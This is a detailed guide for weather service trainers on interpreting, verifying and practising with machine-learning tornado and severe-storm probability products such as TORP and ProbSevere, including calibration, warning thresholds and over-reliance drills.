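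The correction also fails if the forecaster picked the storms using information already in the score. Suppose an office examines only storms with strong shear, and 10 percent of those produce a tornado instead of 1 percent. Raising TORP's probabilities to match would count the shear twice, because TORP already takes it into account.

Finally, the score must have been reliable at the stated base rate, and TORP's raw scores probably never reflected a base rate of 10.4 percent, because the extra weight on tornadic examples made both classes count equally in training. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that such weights, rather than the mix of training cases, set the base rate built into a model's probabilities. A better starting point for TORP is its test data, in which 6.9 percent of samples were tornadic and values above about 55 percent were reliable. Starting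 from a base rate of 6.9 percent, a stated 60 percent would become about 17 percent at the assumed base rate of 1 percent. This estimate is still rough, because the test samples were single radar scans and the forecaster is thinking about whole storms.

Developers often recalibrate a product before forecasters see it. A common method is isotonic regression, which maps the raw score to the observed frequency using a curve that never falls. Flora and colleagues used it on all three sets of probabilities in their 2026 study. The results were close to the diagonal, although the neural network's probabilities were still somewhat too high between 30 and 80 percent. If the developers recalibrated on cases like the office's own, the probabilities already include the base-rate correction. A forecaster who applied it again would turn a sound 8 percent into less than 1 percent. Trainers should ask the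 developer which cases were used for recalibration and what share of them had the event.

Recalibrated probabilities can look too low. *Radar Maxima* (2025) describes a calibrated heavy-rain product whose testers complained that calibration lowered the probabilities too much compared with uncalibrated products. They may have been right, since the product missed some heavy rain, including on the north coast of Germany. But they needed a reliability diagram to judge it, because uncalibrated numbers are a poor standard.

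### From a probability to a warning

Suppose the chance of a tornado is *p*, a false alarm costs *c_f* and a miss costs *c_m*. Warning has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c_f*, and not warning has an expected cost of *p* × *c_m*. Warning is the cheaper choice when

p > c_f / (c_f + c_m)

Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, apply this rule to an invented river town. At 3 metres the river floods a causeway. Residents consider a missed flood and a false alarm equally bad, so the threshold is 50 percent. At 4 metres the school has to close, and a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold falls to 25 percent. At 6 metres a third of the town is cut off, and a miss is four times as bad, so the threshold is 20 percent. These weights come from consulting the community, and verification can't supply them.

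The threshold applies to the forecaster's own probability after examining the storm. An office that considers a missed tornado three times as bad as a false alarm should warn at 25 percent. In the base-rate example, a score of 50 percent corresponds to a real probability of 8 percent, so the score alone would not justify a warning. The score would have to reach about 79 percent for the corrected probability to pass 25 percent. If the radar shows a debris signature, the forecaster's own probability will be far above the threshold regardless of the score. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a global weather model, uses a version of the same rule and states that it gives the best decisions when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated.

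In the testbed experiments described earlier, forecasters typically issued tornado warnings at probabilities of 25 to 60 percent. Under the formula, a threshold of 60 percent, taken literally, means that a false alarm is one and a half times as bad as a miss, and few forecasters would agree with that. More likely, those who waited for 60 percent had noticed that the probabilities were too high and discounted them.

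Developers often recommend the cut-off that gives the highest CSI, and this can differ a lot from the office's threshold. Lowering the cut-off raises the CSI as long as the odds of a tornado in the added storms are greater than the CSI itself. For reliable probabilities, the best cut-off is therefore

CSI / (1 + CSI)

where CSI is the highest value the product can reach. If that is 0.36, the best cut-off is 26 percent, which amounts to treating a miss as 2.8 times as bad as a false alarm. If it is only 0.11, the best cut-off is 10 percent and a miss counts nine times as much. Missing a tornado does not become three times as harmful because the product is worse or tornadoes are rarer, so an office that adopts the highest-CSI cut-off has let the product's quality set its warning policy.

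Loveday and colleagues argue that ranking probability forecasts by the critical success index (CSI) can mislead, and they recommend comparing products at the thresholds on which people act. When they did this for thunderstorm forecasts over tropical Australian waters, the meteorologists did better than the older automated system at some thresholds and worse at others.

### Reading TORP's scores critically

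The first row below gives TORP's main scores at a 50 percent cut-off. The developers also evaluated it on other sets of cases, and comparing the results is a good exercise. The last row is calculated from the published counts, assuming a base rate of 1 percent.

| Cases | Tornadic share | POD | FAR | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test samples, 2017–2018 | 6.9% | 57% | 50% | 0.36 |
| Samples tied to storm reports within 100 km of a radar | 34% | 61% | 17% | 0.54 |
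| Discrete storms that the developers classified by hand | 49% | 57% | 10% | Not given |
| Assumed local storms | 1% | 57% | 88% | 0.11 |

TORP is the same in every row. The POD hardly changes, because it is calculated only from tornadic cases. The FAR ranges from 10 to 88 percent, mainly because the share of tornadic cases changes. TORP flagged a slightly larger share of non-tornadic samples in the second row (7 percent) than in the first (5 percent), yet its FAR was about a third as high in the second row. The effect was even larger for the older detection algorithm, whose FAR was 4 percent when the developers counted only detections near storm reports and 72 percent when they added the rest.

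This also helps in interpreting TORP's poor record in the western states. Only 1.7 percent of the training samples from there were tornadic. At that base rate, TORP's national detection rates would produce a FAR of about 81 percent even without any regional weakness, so the 85 percent found there is unsurprising. The low POD does suggest a regional weakness, because the rarity of tornadoes alone can't explain it.

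Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were correct, is the least useful score for tornadoes. TORP's accuracy is 92 percent, but a product that never predicted a tornado would have scored 93 percent on the same data.

TORP's developers say that its 50 percent FAR is not directly comparable to that of Weather Service tornado warnings, which was about 70 percent from 2016 to 2018. They scored TORP on single radar scans, so a long-lived tornado counts many times, while a warning covers an area for a longer period and counts once. Forecasters also warn before a tornado forms, whereas TORP's task was to recognise one already in progress.

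### The 2018 warnings

*Possible Influences on National Weather Service Tornado Warnings*, a 2025 student project by Holiday, Baldwin and colleagues, gives advice that forecasters could easily take too literally. The project matched 1,722 of the 2,010 tornado warnings from 2018 with a TORP detection before or near the time of issue. The other 288 had too little rotation for TORP or faulty radar data. Forecasters did not have TORP in operations that year, so it did not influence the warnings.

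The researchers then tested what would have happened if forecasters had issued a warning whenever TORP reached a set threshold. A threshold of 30 percent would have caught about 80 percent of the tornadoes, and about 40 percent of the flagged storms would have been tornadic. A threshold of 40 percent would have caught about 60 percent of the tornadoes, with slightly fewer false alarms for each hit. Holiday and colleagues conclude that 30 to 40 percent is a good threshold for issuing warnings.

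But every storm in the test already had a tornado warning, which means a forecaster had judged it dangerous, and about 35 percent produced a tornado. The results therefore can't show how many false alarms a 30 percent threshold would cause among the far more numerous storms without warnings. At most, they are relevant to using TORP as a second check before issuing a warning.

The case for the threshold is weak even for that purpose. Holiday and colleagues compare it favourably with the forecasters' overall record for 2018, a POD of about 50 percent. But that figure apparently includes tornadoes that had no warning, whereas the threshold was tested only on 1,722 warned storms, among which the forecasters had by definition caught every tornado. Using the rounded figures, about 600 of these warnings had a tornado and 1,120 did not. A 30 percent threshold would have cancelled roughly 120 of the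 warnings with a tornado and 400 of those without, avoiding a little over three false alarms for each tornado missed. An office that considers a miss more than about three times as bad as a false alarm would be worse off using the threshold.

The old rule of 30 knots of rotational velocity did nearly as well on the same storms, with a POD of about 70 percent and a similar share of correct warnings. But most weakly rotating storms were missing from the data, because forecasters had used rotation to decide which storms to warn on. Any measure of rotation will look less useful among the storms that remain, so the comparison does not show that TORP adds little.

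The project also found that warnings verified least often in the most sparsely populated third of areas, with fewer than 7 people per square kilometre. Forecasters may worry less about false alarms there, or fewer people may be around to see the tornadoes. The data can't separate these explanations.

### Checking a product locally

An office can run its own check with a season of archived data. The procedure below uses TORP but would work for any product that gives probabilities.

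1. **Write down the rules first.** Record the software version, the cut-off, what counts as an event, and how close in time and distance a report must be. TORP's developers accepted tornado reports within 5 minutes and 20 kilometres when they labelled areas of strong rotation. Looser rules produce more hits, so nobody should adjust them after seeing the scores.

2. **Choose the cases before looking at the results.** Take every storm in a fixed period, or every storm on days drawn at random. Offices naturally want to review the memorable tornadoes, but *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that picking cases because something extreme happened makes even a well-calibrated forecast look too low. If ten storms get 30 percent and three produce tornadoes, the forecasts were right. Someone who reviews only those three will find three tornadoes with a forecast of just 30 percent.

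3. **Include the non-events.** The list needs storms without warnings and storms with low probabilities. If there are too many, score a random tenth of the quiet ones and count each as ten.

4. **Enter each storm once.** Use the probability from a moment fixed in advance, such as the first scan at or above 20 percent, with a separate entry for storms that never reached it. Taking the highest value afterwards would make every storm look worse than it did to the forecaster. Counting every scan would turn one long-lived storm into dozens of cases.

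5. **Work out how many cases the question needs.** For a margin of *m* either side of a proportion *p*, at the usual 95 percent confidence, the number is about 3.84 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *m*². If the FAR is near 50 percent, the office needs 24 detections to know it within 20 percentage points and 96 to know it within 10. Storms on the same day tend to resemble one another, so the true requirement is higher. The POD is harder, because the 96 cases must all be tornadoes. If 1 percent of storms are tornadic, that means examining nearly 10,000 storms, and most offices would have to pool their data with their neighbours'.

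6. **Mark the doubtful outcomes.** A storm at night or over empty country may have produced a tornado that nobody reported. Calculate the FAR once with these storms counted as non-tornadic and once without them. If someone searches the radar archive for debris signatures, they should search the storms with low probabilities just as carefully. Looking only where TORP gave a high probability would find extra hits and never any extra misses.

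7. **Score something else on the same storms.** The 30-knot rule and ProbSevere are obvious choices. The comparison is fair even if the local base rate is unusual, because it is the same for both. It still concerns the products alone, and how well a forecaster does with one of them needs a separate measurement.

Suppose the check finds 41 detections at 50 percent or higher, and 17 of them had a tornado. That is 41 percent, but with so few cases the long-run figure could plausibly be between 28 and 57 percent. The office should write the counts, the range and the dates on the failure sheet so that nobody reads the 41 percent as exact.

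## Building practice cases in which the guidance is sometimes wrong

A forecaster who has studied the failure sheet can still forget it when handling three storms at once. Checking the velocity data after a sudden jump in TORP's probability has to become routine, so forecasters need repeated practice on cases where the check sometimes changes their decision. If the guidance is right in every practice case, the check never changes the decision and forecasters learn to skip it.

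### The tools available

Every Weather Service office received a Weather Event Simulator in the fall of 2001. *Weather Event Simulator Best Practices* (Ferree, Quoetone and colleagues) describes the original as a low-cost computer with scripts that hid archived data and then revealed it as if in real time. It recommends the simulator for trying new software, since a real warning event is a bad time to experiment. Some training officers sat through a simulation with each forecaster and learned that person's strengths and weaknesses. Forecasters can now also use a cloud version.

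The National Weather Service's *Instructions for Launching Simulations* describes the severe weather track's replay of storms near Sioux Falls, South Dakota, on July 5, 2022. A script delivers storm reports during the replay, and the forecaster draws warnings in the usual software. The standard version takes about two hours, plus usually 15 to 30 minutes to load the case.

Short drills are much quicker to run. In the core course's flash flood drills, described on the National Weather Service's *FF Applied Performance Drills* page, students open a case from March 2021 and freeze the clock at 23:16 UTC so that everyone works from the same data. The agency's *WES Case Student Guide* (2025) describes a newer set in which students follow an instructor's video and identify storm features on archived radar data. These drills teach students how to carry out a task, but a trainer could use the same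 frozen clock to ask them whether to warn on one storm.

The Severe Weather Forecast Challenge grew out of a 2011 contest that Spannagle, Holtz and colleagues describe in *A Case in Experiential Learning*. Students placed a pin on a map where they expected a tornado, damaging wind or hail, or forecast no severe weather, and wrote down their reasoning. Their score depended partly on the pin's distance from the nearest severe weather report. An instructor discussed the forecasts online each week. The students issued 1,513 forecasts in 17 weeks, and 36 students completed the required 30. They liked the contest, but Spannagle and colleagues acknowledge that they had no impartial way to measure whether anyone improved.

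The contest would need different scoring before trainers used it to give forecasters practice in deciding when to rely on guidance. Only a student's two best forecasts each week counted, and only the 15 best weeks, so a bad forecast often didn't lower the student's score. A pin also doesn't show how confident the student was.

| Tool | What it exercises well | What it exercises poorly |
|---|---|---|
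| Full replay on the simulator | Choosing which storm to examine; working under time pressure; deciding when to look at the guidance | Repetition, because two hours may include only a few decisions that depend on the guidance |
| Short drill with a frozen clock | One check, repeated on many storms | Ranking storms and handling a busy sector, because the trainer has already picked the storm |
| Forecast Challenge with live debrief | Making many scored forecasts and explaining them | Warning decisions, because students forecast before storms form |
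| In-person workshop | Teamwork, and reasoning aloud in front of an instructor | Keeping a habit alive, because forecasters normally attend once |

Forecasters learn the checks best in short drills, and a full replay can then show whether they still make them when they are busy. The National Weather Service's *Use of Weather Event Simulator* (2008) required everyone with warning duties to complete at least four simulations a year, including one before each significant weather season. Four sessions a year is still a sensible target for an office, whether or not that rule remains in force. The sessions can be short. *A New Generation of NWS Warning-Decision Training* (Schoor and Mahoney, 2017) reports that the trainers moved to shorter simulated events after the older advanced course grew to 150 hours.

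### Picking the cases

Trainers should use real failures where they can. If they instead add a false probability to an ordinary storm, the forecaster will have no noisy velocities or redrawn outlines to find, and will learn only that the guidance is sometimes wrong for no visible reason.

The archive may not contain the guidance the practice case needs. A case from 2022 predates ProbSevere's third version, so it probably has the older version's probabilities, if it has any. For TORP, an office will probably have to ask the developers to run it on the archived radar data.

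Running the current model on an old storm can also make its guidance look too good, because a model often does better on storms it learned from than on new ones. The Sioux Falls case, for example, falls within the period that ProbSevere's developers used to train and test version 3. Practice with ProbSevere should therefore use storms from 2024 or later. For TORP, storms after 2018 avoid both the training and the test data.

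The outcome alone doesn't show whether the guidance was misleading in a given case. Two experienced forecasters can instead study each storm separately, without seeing the guidance or the outcome, and write down what the evidence supported. If they agree and the guidance contradicted them, it was misleading. If they disagree, the storm is a close call, which is useful for discussion but not for scoring. Both can be wrong, so the trainer should drop a case if a later damage survey shows that they both misread the storm.

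The set also needs cases in which the guidance looks wrong but is right, such as the 2025 CIMSS case, in which the merged storm was strengthening. Without such cases, forecasters would learn to reject the guidance whenever they see a merger. Trainers should also hide dates and place names, since forecasters remember famous storms.

### How often the guidance should fail

Suppose a product is right nine times in ten and a trainer picks ten storms at random. The chance that none of them shows a failure is

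0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

so about a third of trainees would finish without seeing one. A 95 percent chance of at least one failure takes 29 storms. Even that may not include the failure the trainer wants to teach. If there are eight equally common kinds of failure, ten random storms include a particular one only about 12 percent of the time.

Trainers can deliberately include cases in which the guidance fails, for example 40 in every 100, but this changes how often a warning sign indicates misleading guidance. If a sudden jump in probability occurs in 80 percent of misleading cases and 10 percent of sound ones, 32 of the 38 jumps in those 100 cases would occur in misleading ones. That proportion would be lower if failures were rarer.

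| | Misleading cases with a jump | Sound cases with a jump | Chance that a jump means misleading guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice: 40 of 100 cases misleading | 32 | 6 | 84% |
| On shift: 10 of 100 cases misleading | 8 | 9 | 47% |

A forecaster who rejects the guidance after every jump is usually right in the practice cases, but would be wrong slightly more than half the time on shift. A jump is still a good reason to check the velocity data, but not to reject the probability without checking.

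Practice scores can also reward distrust. Take two imaginary forecasters who each work through 40 cases, 16 of them misleading:

| | Correct when guidance was sound (of 24) | Correct when guidance was misleading (of 16) | Practice score | Expected score on shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 22 | 8 | 75% | 88% |
| Second forecaster | 16 | 14 | 75% | 69% |

Two forecasters can get the same practice score when one mostly accepts wrong guidance and the other mostly rejects sound guidance. The second would do much worse on shift, where the guidance is usually sound, so a trainer should report the two kinds of error separately. This comparison treats every error as equally serious, and an office that is more concerned about missed tornadoes than false alarms would have to weight the errors accordingly.

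Trainers need to tell forecasters the guidance's true failure rate before the first case and again at the end, and say which storms the rate covers. Someone who hears that TORP is 92 percent accurate and then practises only on flagged storms will misjudge how often a high value is a false alarm. Accuracy also depends on outcomes, so an office that wants to know how often the guidance was misleading has to count its own reviewed cases.

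One of the four yearly sessions could use storms picked at random from the past season. If the guidance fails on one storm in ten, a session of eight storms has a 43 percent chance of including no failures. Such a session is probably the best way for forecasters to learn how rare failures are.

The right mix of cases may also depend on the forecaster's experience. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites research, some of it on radiologists, in which experts tended to reject good advice and novices tended to accept bad advice. If warning forecasters are similar, veterans need more cases in which the guidance is right and their first impression is wrong. The office can check this against its own two counts.

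### Judging before seeing the probability

A trainer has to decide whether forecasters should commit to a judgement before they see the guidance. Requiring this is what psychologists call a cognitive forcing function, which is anything that interrupts quick acceptance and makes people think first. In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), 199 people recruited online looked at photographs of meals and tried to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time.

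Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to click a button to see it, decide first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds. The three forcing methods did not differ significantly from one another, so the results combine them:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
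| Chose correctly over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance but didn't remove it, and people with no AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The overall score barely changed because, by a rough calculation from these averages, correct choices fell from about 72 percent to 67 percent when the AI was right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also describes forcing as reducing reliance on correct predictions. That loss would matter more in a product that is right nine times in ten than it did here.

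The participants in the study above were not experts, and nothing serious depended on their answers. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested 19 veterinary radiologists on 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings from the start, and eight had to record their own first. When the AI marked a finding as present, the eleven agreed 71 percent of the time and the eight agreed 65 percent of the time.

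For findings on which experts usually agree, having radiologists judge before seeing the AI's answer lowered their accuracy from 96 to 94 percent when the AI was right and raised it from 62 to 66 percent when the AI was wrong. The study had too few participants to be sure of either difference. Overall accuracy was about 90 percent in both groups, compared with 94 percent for the AI alone. The radiologists who judged first changed their minds in only 5 percent of the cases where they had disagreed with the AI. A warning forecaster could also hold too firmly to a first impression.

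The effect also nearly disappeared for findings that need immediate care, where agreement was 67 and 65 percent. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into these findings. Tornado warnings are at least as serious, so forecasters may already be careful enough with them that forcing adds little.

Other results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) found that three forcing methods failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people making decisions about psychiatric violence risk. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists moved their estimates roughly halfway toward the AI's advice, whether that made them better or worse.

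Asking people to reflect after they have seen the advice is no more certain to work. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested two kinds of reflection prompt on 214 people who were checking AI-written plans and drafts. Neither significantly reduced over-reliance compared with no prompt. People asked about a plan's assumptions had the highest raw accuracy, but after adjustment for differences between people and tasks, they did worse than people given no prompt. Adding "What could be wrong here?" to a form therefore probably won't help trainees much.

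The added time is also uncertain. Both groups of radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image. But in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people in a hurry decided significantly faster when they saw the AI's advice from the start. A 30-second wait on each of five storms would total two and a half minutes, more than half of the time I-SPIDA once allowed for one storm.

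On this evidence, offices shouldn't require forecasters on shift to make their own judgement before seeing the guidance. In training, however, forecasters should do so in about half the cases, because a trainer can recognise over-reliance only by knowing what the forecaster would have decided without the guidance. In the other cases, forecasters should see the guidance probability from the start, as they will on shift.

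### Feedback on a single storm

Forecasters can learn little about whether a probability was right from whether a single storm produced a tornado. Suppose a product gives a 60 percent chance of a tornado, and a trainee wonders whether the true chance is only 30 percent. The chance of no tornado is 70 percent if the trainee's figure is right and 40 percent if the product's is. A storm without a tornado is therefore only 1.75 times as likely under the trainee's figure, which should hardly change the trainee's mind. But if six of 20 such storms produce tornadoes, that result is about 40 times as likely under a true chance of 30 percent as under 60 percent.

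Good decisions can also have bad outcomes. A forecaster who correctly follows a 25 percent warning threshold will issue many false alarms, and a trainer who praises only the warnings that verify will teach forecasters to wait until they are more certain.

Forecasters should therefore get feedback on the evidence right after each decision, while they still remember what led to it. The facilitator shows what the two reviewers concluded and which sign on the radar mattered. The tornado reports can wait until the end of the session, so that a surprise in one case doesn't affect the next.

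For each case, the office records whether the guidance was sound and whether the forecaster followed it, which places the decision in one of the four outcomes from the first section. It also records the forecaster's own probability, because probabilities can be checked against the observed weather once there are enough of them. Scores should accumulate over several sessions, since one session with three misleading cases gives almost no evidence about an individual. Even four sessions give only 12 misleading cases, so early results are better for choosing the next practice cases than for grading people.

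### The debrief

The National Weather Service already uses debriefs. Students in the 2024 severe weather track had to attend one of six live sessions on the Forecast Challenge, and the agency warned them that it could not record the sessions or offer a replacement. The track's simulation has an online debriefing module instead. A module is enough to explain the storm, but practice on reliance needs a person to lead the discussion and ask forecasters why they didn't check the velocity data.

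The facilitator should begin with the cases on which the group disagreed and let forecasters explain their decisions before hearing the reviewers' view. Correct decisions based on poor reasoning deserve as much attention as errors. For example, a forecaster might correctly reject a 90 percent tornado probability because "TORP is always too high," but the same reasoning would also lead them to reject a high probability when a tornado does occur.

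Trainers can also build practice cases from real events. Ferree and colleagues describe offices that replayed recent local storms to see which data had been available and whether forecasters could easily have viewed them. If the office also saved the guidance, the forecaster who worked the storm can show when the guidance appeared and what it changed.

### Illustration: a 60-minute exercise with TORP

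An hour is a familiar length for this kind of training. *Data Fusion in Short-Term Severe Local Storm Forecasts and Warnings Exercise* (Bikos, LaDue and Christian) spends 60 minutes on one thunderstorm from June 2019 and teaches forecasters to combine video of the storm with other data. The exercise below uses eight shorter cases to give forecasters repeated practice. The cases are invented, and an office should replace them with archived storms of the same kinds. The exercise is untested and assumes that TORP's probability is misleading for one storm in ten.

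**Materials:** eight frozen cases, each with the last four radar scans, a summary of the surrounding air and the TORP failure sheet.

| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 0–5 | The facilitator explains that TORP misleads in about one storm in ten locally, but more often in this exercise. |
| 5–37 | Forecasters work alone through eight cases of four minutes each: three to decide and one for feedback on the evidence. |
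| 37–42 | The facilitator reveals the outcomes. Forecasters count their correct decisions separately for sound and misleading guidance. |
| 42–57 | Group debrief. |
| 57–60 | The facilitator repeats the true rate. Each forecaster writes down one check to make on the next shift. |

In cases 1 to 4, forecasters have 90 seconds without TORP and then 90 seconds with it. In cases 5 to 8, they see TORP from the start.

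| Case | What the forecaster sees | TORP | Guidance | Decision the evidence supports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compact 40-knot rotation at several heights, in favourable air | 65% | Sound | Tornado warning | No tornado |
| 2 | Noisy velocities and weak echo under an intense hail core, with no rotation higher up | Jumps from 15% to 90% | Misleading | No tornado warning; consider one for hail | No tornado |
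| 3 | Broad, weak rotation that fades over three scans | 10% | Sound | No tornado warning | No tornado |
| 4 | Clean velocities, tight rotation and a debris signature | Jumps from 30% to 75% | Sound | Tornado warning | Tornado |
| 5 | A long strip of shear in a squall line, with no compact rotation | 55% | Misleading | No tornado warning | No tornado |
| 6 | Tight 45-knot rotation in favourable air, but the dual-polarization data are blank | 20% | Misleading | Tornado warning | Tornado |
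| 7 | 31-knot rotation, 90 kilometres from the radar, in marginal air | 35% | Close call | Either; not scored | Tornado |
| 8 | A large hailstorm, with a small 38-knot circulation in the storm behind it | 60% on the second storm | Sound | Tornado warning on the second storm | Tornado |

**Prompts before TORP appears (cases 1–4 only)**

- What is the chance that this storm has a tornado now?
- Would you issue a tornado warning?
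- Which piece of evidence matters most?

**Prompts once TORP is visible (all cases)**

- What did you check after seeing the number?
- What is your final probability?
- What is your final decision?

**Debrief questions**

1. TORP jumped in cases 2 and 4. What on the radar distinguished them?
2. In case 6, did the low number make you stop looking?
3. Would you have found the second circulation in case 8 without TORP?
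4. When did TORP change your decision, and what other evidence supported the change?
5. Case 1 produced no tornado. Would you warn on the same evidence again?
6. What would have made case 7 an easier decision?
7. In your next ten storms on shift, how many times do you expect TORP to mislead you?

The last question checks whether the exercise has taught forecasters to distrust the guidance. The expected answer is about one. If most of the group says three or four, they have learned the exercise's failure rate rather than the guidance's usual one, and the next session should use storms picked at random.

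## Keeping training current as products and staff change

Practice cases and failure sheets eventually go out of date. Forecasters using ProbSevere's second version learned to look for 70 percent, and that lesson worked for almost five years. The third version, which replaced it in the summer of 2025, worked best at 40 to 60 percent, though its numbers looked the same on the screen.

### Four versions of ProbSevere

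| Version | Status | Method | What the probability covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | In experimental use from at least 2016 | One naive Bayes model | Any severe weather from a storm in the next hour |
| 2 | Operational from October 14, 2020 | Three naive Bayes models | Hail, wind and tornado separately, plus the highest of the three |
| 3 | Operational since summer 2025 | Four boosted-tree models | The same hazards, with a separate model for any severe weather |
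| 4 | Experimental in August 2026 | A model that reads weather data as images, without storm outlines | Any severe weather within 15 kilometres and 45 minutes of a point |

*NOAA ProbSevere v2.0* (Cintineo, Pavolonis and colleagues, 2020) reports that forecasters at the testbeds had asked for a separate probability for each hazard. The second version provided this but kept the naive Bayes method, which treats every predictor as independent evidence. If 10 percent of storms are severe, the odds that a storm is severe are 1 to 9. A high hail estimate that is four times as common in severe storms as in others raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 percent. If a second predictor measures much the same thing, the model multiplies the odds by four again and reaches 64 percent without any new evidence. Cintineo and colleagues limited the number of overlapping predictors for this reason,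 but the tornado probabilities were still too high.

ProbSevere version 2 gave a tornado probability of 90 percent during the tornado in Gaylord, Michigan. CIMSS, the developers' institute, pointed out in *ProbSevere (and NUCAPS) with the Gaylord Tornado* that tornadoes follow such values less than 90 percent of the time, and that users would need to adjust their expectations for version 3. A testbed blog post, *Allendale SC tornado* (2022), puts version 3's most skilful probability range for tornadoes at 20 to 40 percent, slightly wider than the range in the developers' talk from the same month. Both ranges are based on 2021 data, so an office should treat either as a starting point for its own check.

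Old training material can stay available after the product it describes has been replaced. A CIMSS training page for version 1, still online in November 2025, gives the example of an imaginary storm with estimated hail of three-quarters of an inch, below the severe limit, and a resulting probability of 97 percent. It also reports the model's skill at a cut-off of 80 percent. A forecaster who found this page today would learn to wait for probabilities that the current tornado model almost never gives.

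### Rules of thumb that stopped working

It is tempting to replace "look for 70 percent" with "subtract 20 from the old number". Three storms from the 2022 talk show why this fails:

| Probability | Version 2 | Version 3 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe wind, in a storm with little lightning | 3% | 41% | Reports of fallen trees 7 minutes later |
| Any severe weather | 65% | 23% | No severe reports |
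| Tornado, Winterset, Iowa | 9% | 22% | A tornado |

The developers picked these examples, and all of them favour the new version. But they show that a storm's score can either rise or fall under the new version. Version 3 gives less weight to data from the ground-based lightning network, so a storm with frequent lightning and little else now tends to score lower.

The source of the environmental data also changed. In CIMSS's *Southeast Supercells*, version 3 gave a tornadic storm near Madison, Alabama, a tornado probability of 52 percent. Version 2 gave a much lower probability because its data came from a weather model called the Rapid Refresh, which didn't represent the storm's surroundings well. Version 3 uses the HRRR instead, so forecasters who had learned when to distrust the Rapid Refresh now need to know the HRRR's errors.

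Forecasters also need a new rule for young storms. CIMSS has consistently found that ProbSevere version 3 gives higher probabilities than version 2 early in a storm's life. For a storm that later hit Canton, Illinois, version 3 gave a 30 percent chance of severe weather while the storm was still developing. When the developers set the cloud's growth rate in satellite images to zero, the figure fell to 14 percent. Version 2 barely responded to the same growth because the weak radar and lightning signals kept its probability low. A forecaster who had learned to ignore ProbSevere until a storm matured would now miss some of its most useful output.

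An office can't assume that ProbSevere is unchanged just because its version number is the same. The Weather Service's June 2025 notice of the upgrade says it "re-enables" data from the GOES-East satellite, so version 2 must have been running without them for a time. A lesson about satellite growth rates would have been wrong during that period. ProbSevere also runs inside the Multi-Radar/Multi-Sensor system, which has 135 operational products and changes constantly, according to the University of Oklahoma's *Improved MRMS marks over decade of innovation*. The National Weather Service's *Update of Multi-Radar Multi-Sensor (MRMS) to version 12.3.1* (2026) announced a correction to how that system handles radar data.

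Version 4 would make more of the current lesson out of date. *ProbSevere v4* (Cintineo, 2026) describes a model that doesn't identify or track storms, so forecasters could stop learning about merged and split outlines. In April 2026, the model predicted the probability of severe weather within 20 kilometres of each point. By August, *Even more MCSs* (CIMSS, 2026) gave the distance as 15 kilometres, which cuts the area from about 1,260 to 710 square kilometres. Anything within 15 kilometres is also within 20, so a sound probability for the same point and storm should stay the same or fall after the change.

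In August 2026, both versions had trouble with lines of storms in Indiana and West Virginia that were losing their lightning and radar echo but still producing damaging wind. This weakness may remain after the switch, so trainers should keep the November case from the first section even if they replace other material.

### What an office should do when a product changes

Each office should name one person to be responsible for each product's training, and a deputy in case that person leaves. The science and operations officer is the obvious choice, although a forecaster who likes the product and knows its faults might do the job better. The job has four parts, which nobody has tested together as a procedure.

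**Write a one-page notice.** The official one isn't enough. The National Weather Service described version 3 as more reliable, with better detection and fewer false alarms, but its notice gave no new values for warning decisions. A local notice for that change might have looked like this:

| Question | Entry for the 2025 upgrade |
|---|---|
| What changed? | New method; HRRR data replace the Rapid Refresh; satellite data return |
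| What does the number mean? | Same hazards and same hour, but closer to observed frequencies |
| Which rules should forecasters drop? | Waiting for 60–80 percent; reading "any severe" as the highest of the three hazards |
| What should they use for now? | 40–60 percent for any severe weather and 20–40 percent for tornadoes as the developers' most skilful ranges, not as warning thresholds |
| Where does it still fail? | Shallow or low-lightning storms; squall lines; very weak wind shear; dry microbursts; weak tornadoes |
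| Who can answer questions? | Name and deputy |

*ProbSevere products in the Great Lakes* (Sieglaff, Pavolonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the last three failures. The current quick guide does not list these failures among its limitations, so the person writing the notice has to check other sources too.

Forecasters can learn how a new version differs by comparing both versions on the same storms. The 2025 notice came out 29 days before the planned upgrade and linked to a live feed of the new output, so offices could compare the two in real weather. For archived cases, storms from January 2024 to July 2025 are the best choice because version 2 was in service then and version 3 was not trained on them. The office will probably need to get the version 3 values from the developers.

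Suppose 30 of 200 replayed storms reached 70 percent under version 2, and the thirtieth-highest probability for the same storms under version 3 is 48 percent. With a cut-off of 48 percent, forecasters would examine about as many storms as before. This is a reasonable way to choose which storms to examine, but not to decide when to warn.

**An office should keep a log of local failures.** *ProbTOR in Stratiform Rain* (2019) is a useful example of an entry. In a few sentences, a testbed forecaster named Justin recorded tornado probabilities of about 12 percent in an area of steady, heavy rain. An office log should add the software version, the distance from the radar, what the forecaster did and a saved image. It should also include cases where both the model and forecasters gave false alarms. In one 2026 case, CIMSS noted that version 4 had a strong false alarm area for about an hour over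 northern Michigan, where forecasters had also issued severe thunderstorm warnings.

When a new version arrives, the office should rerun the logged storms first to see which warnings on the failure sheet still apply. Those storms can't show whether the new version is better overall, because they were chosen for the old version's failures. Suppose both versions fail on one storm in ten, and their failures are unrelated. On 20 logged storms, the new version will fail on about two, which looks like a huge improvement even though the overall failure rates are the same. To compare the versions fairly, the office also needs to rerun storms picked at random.

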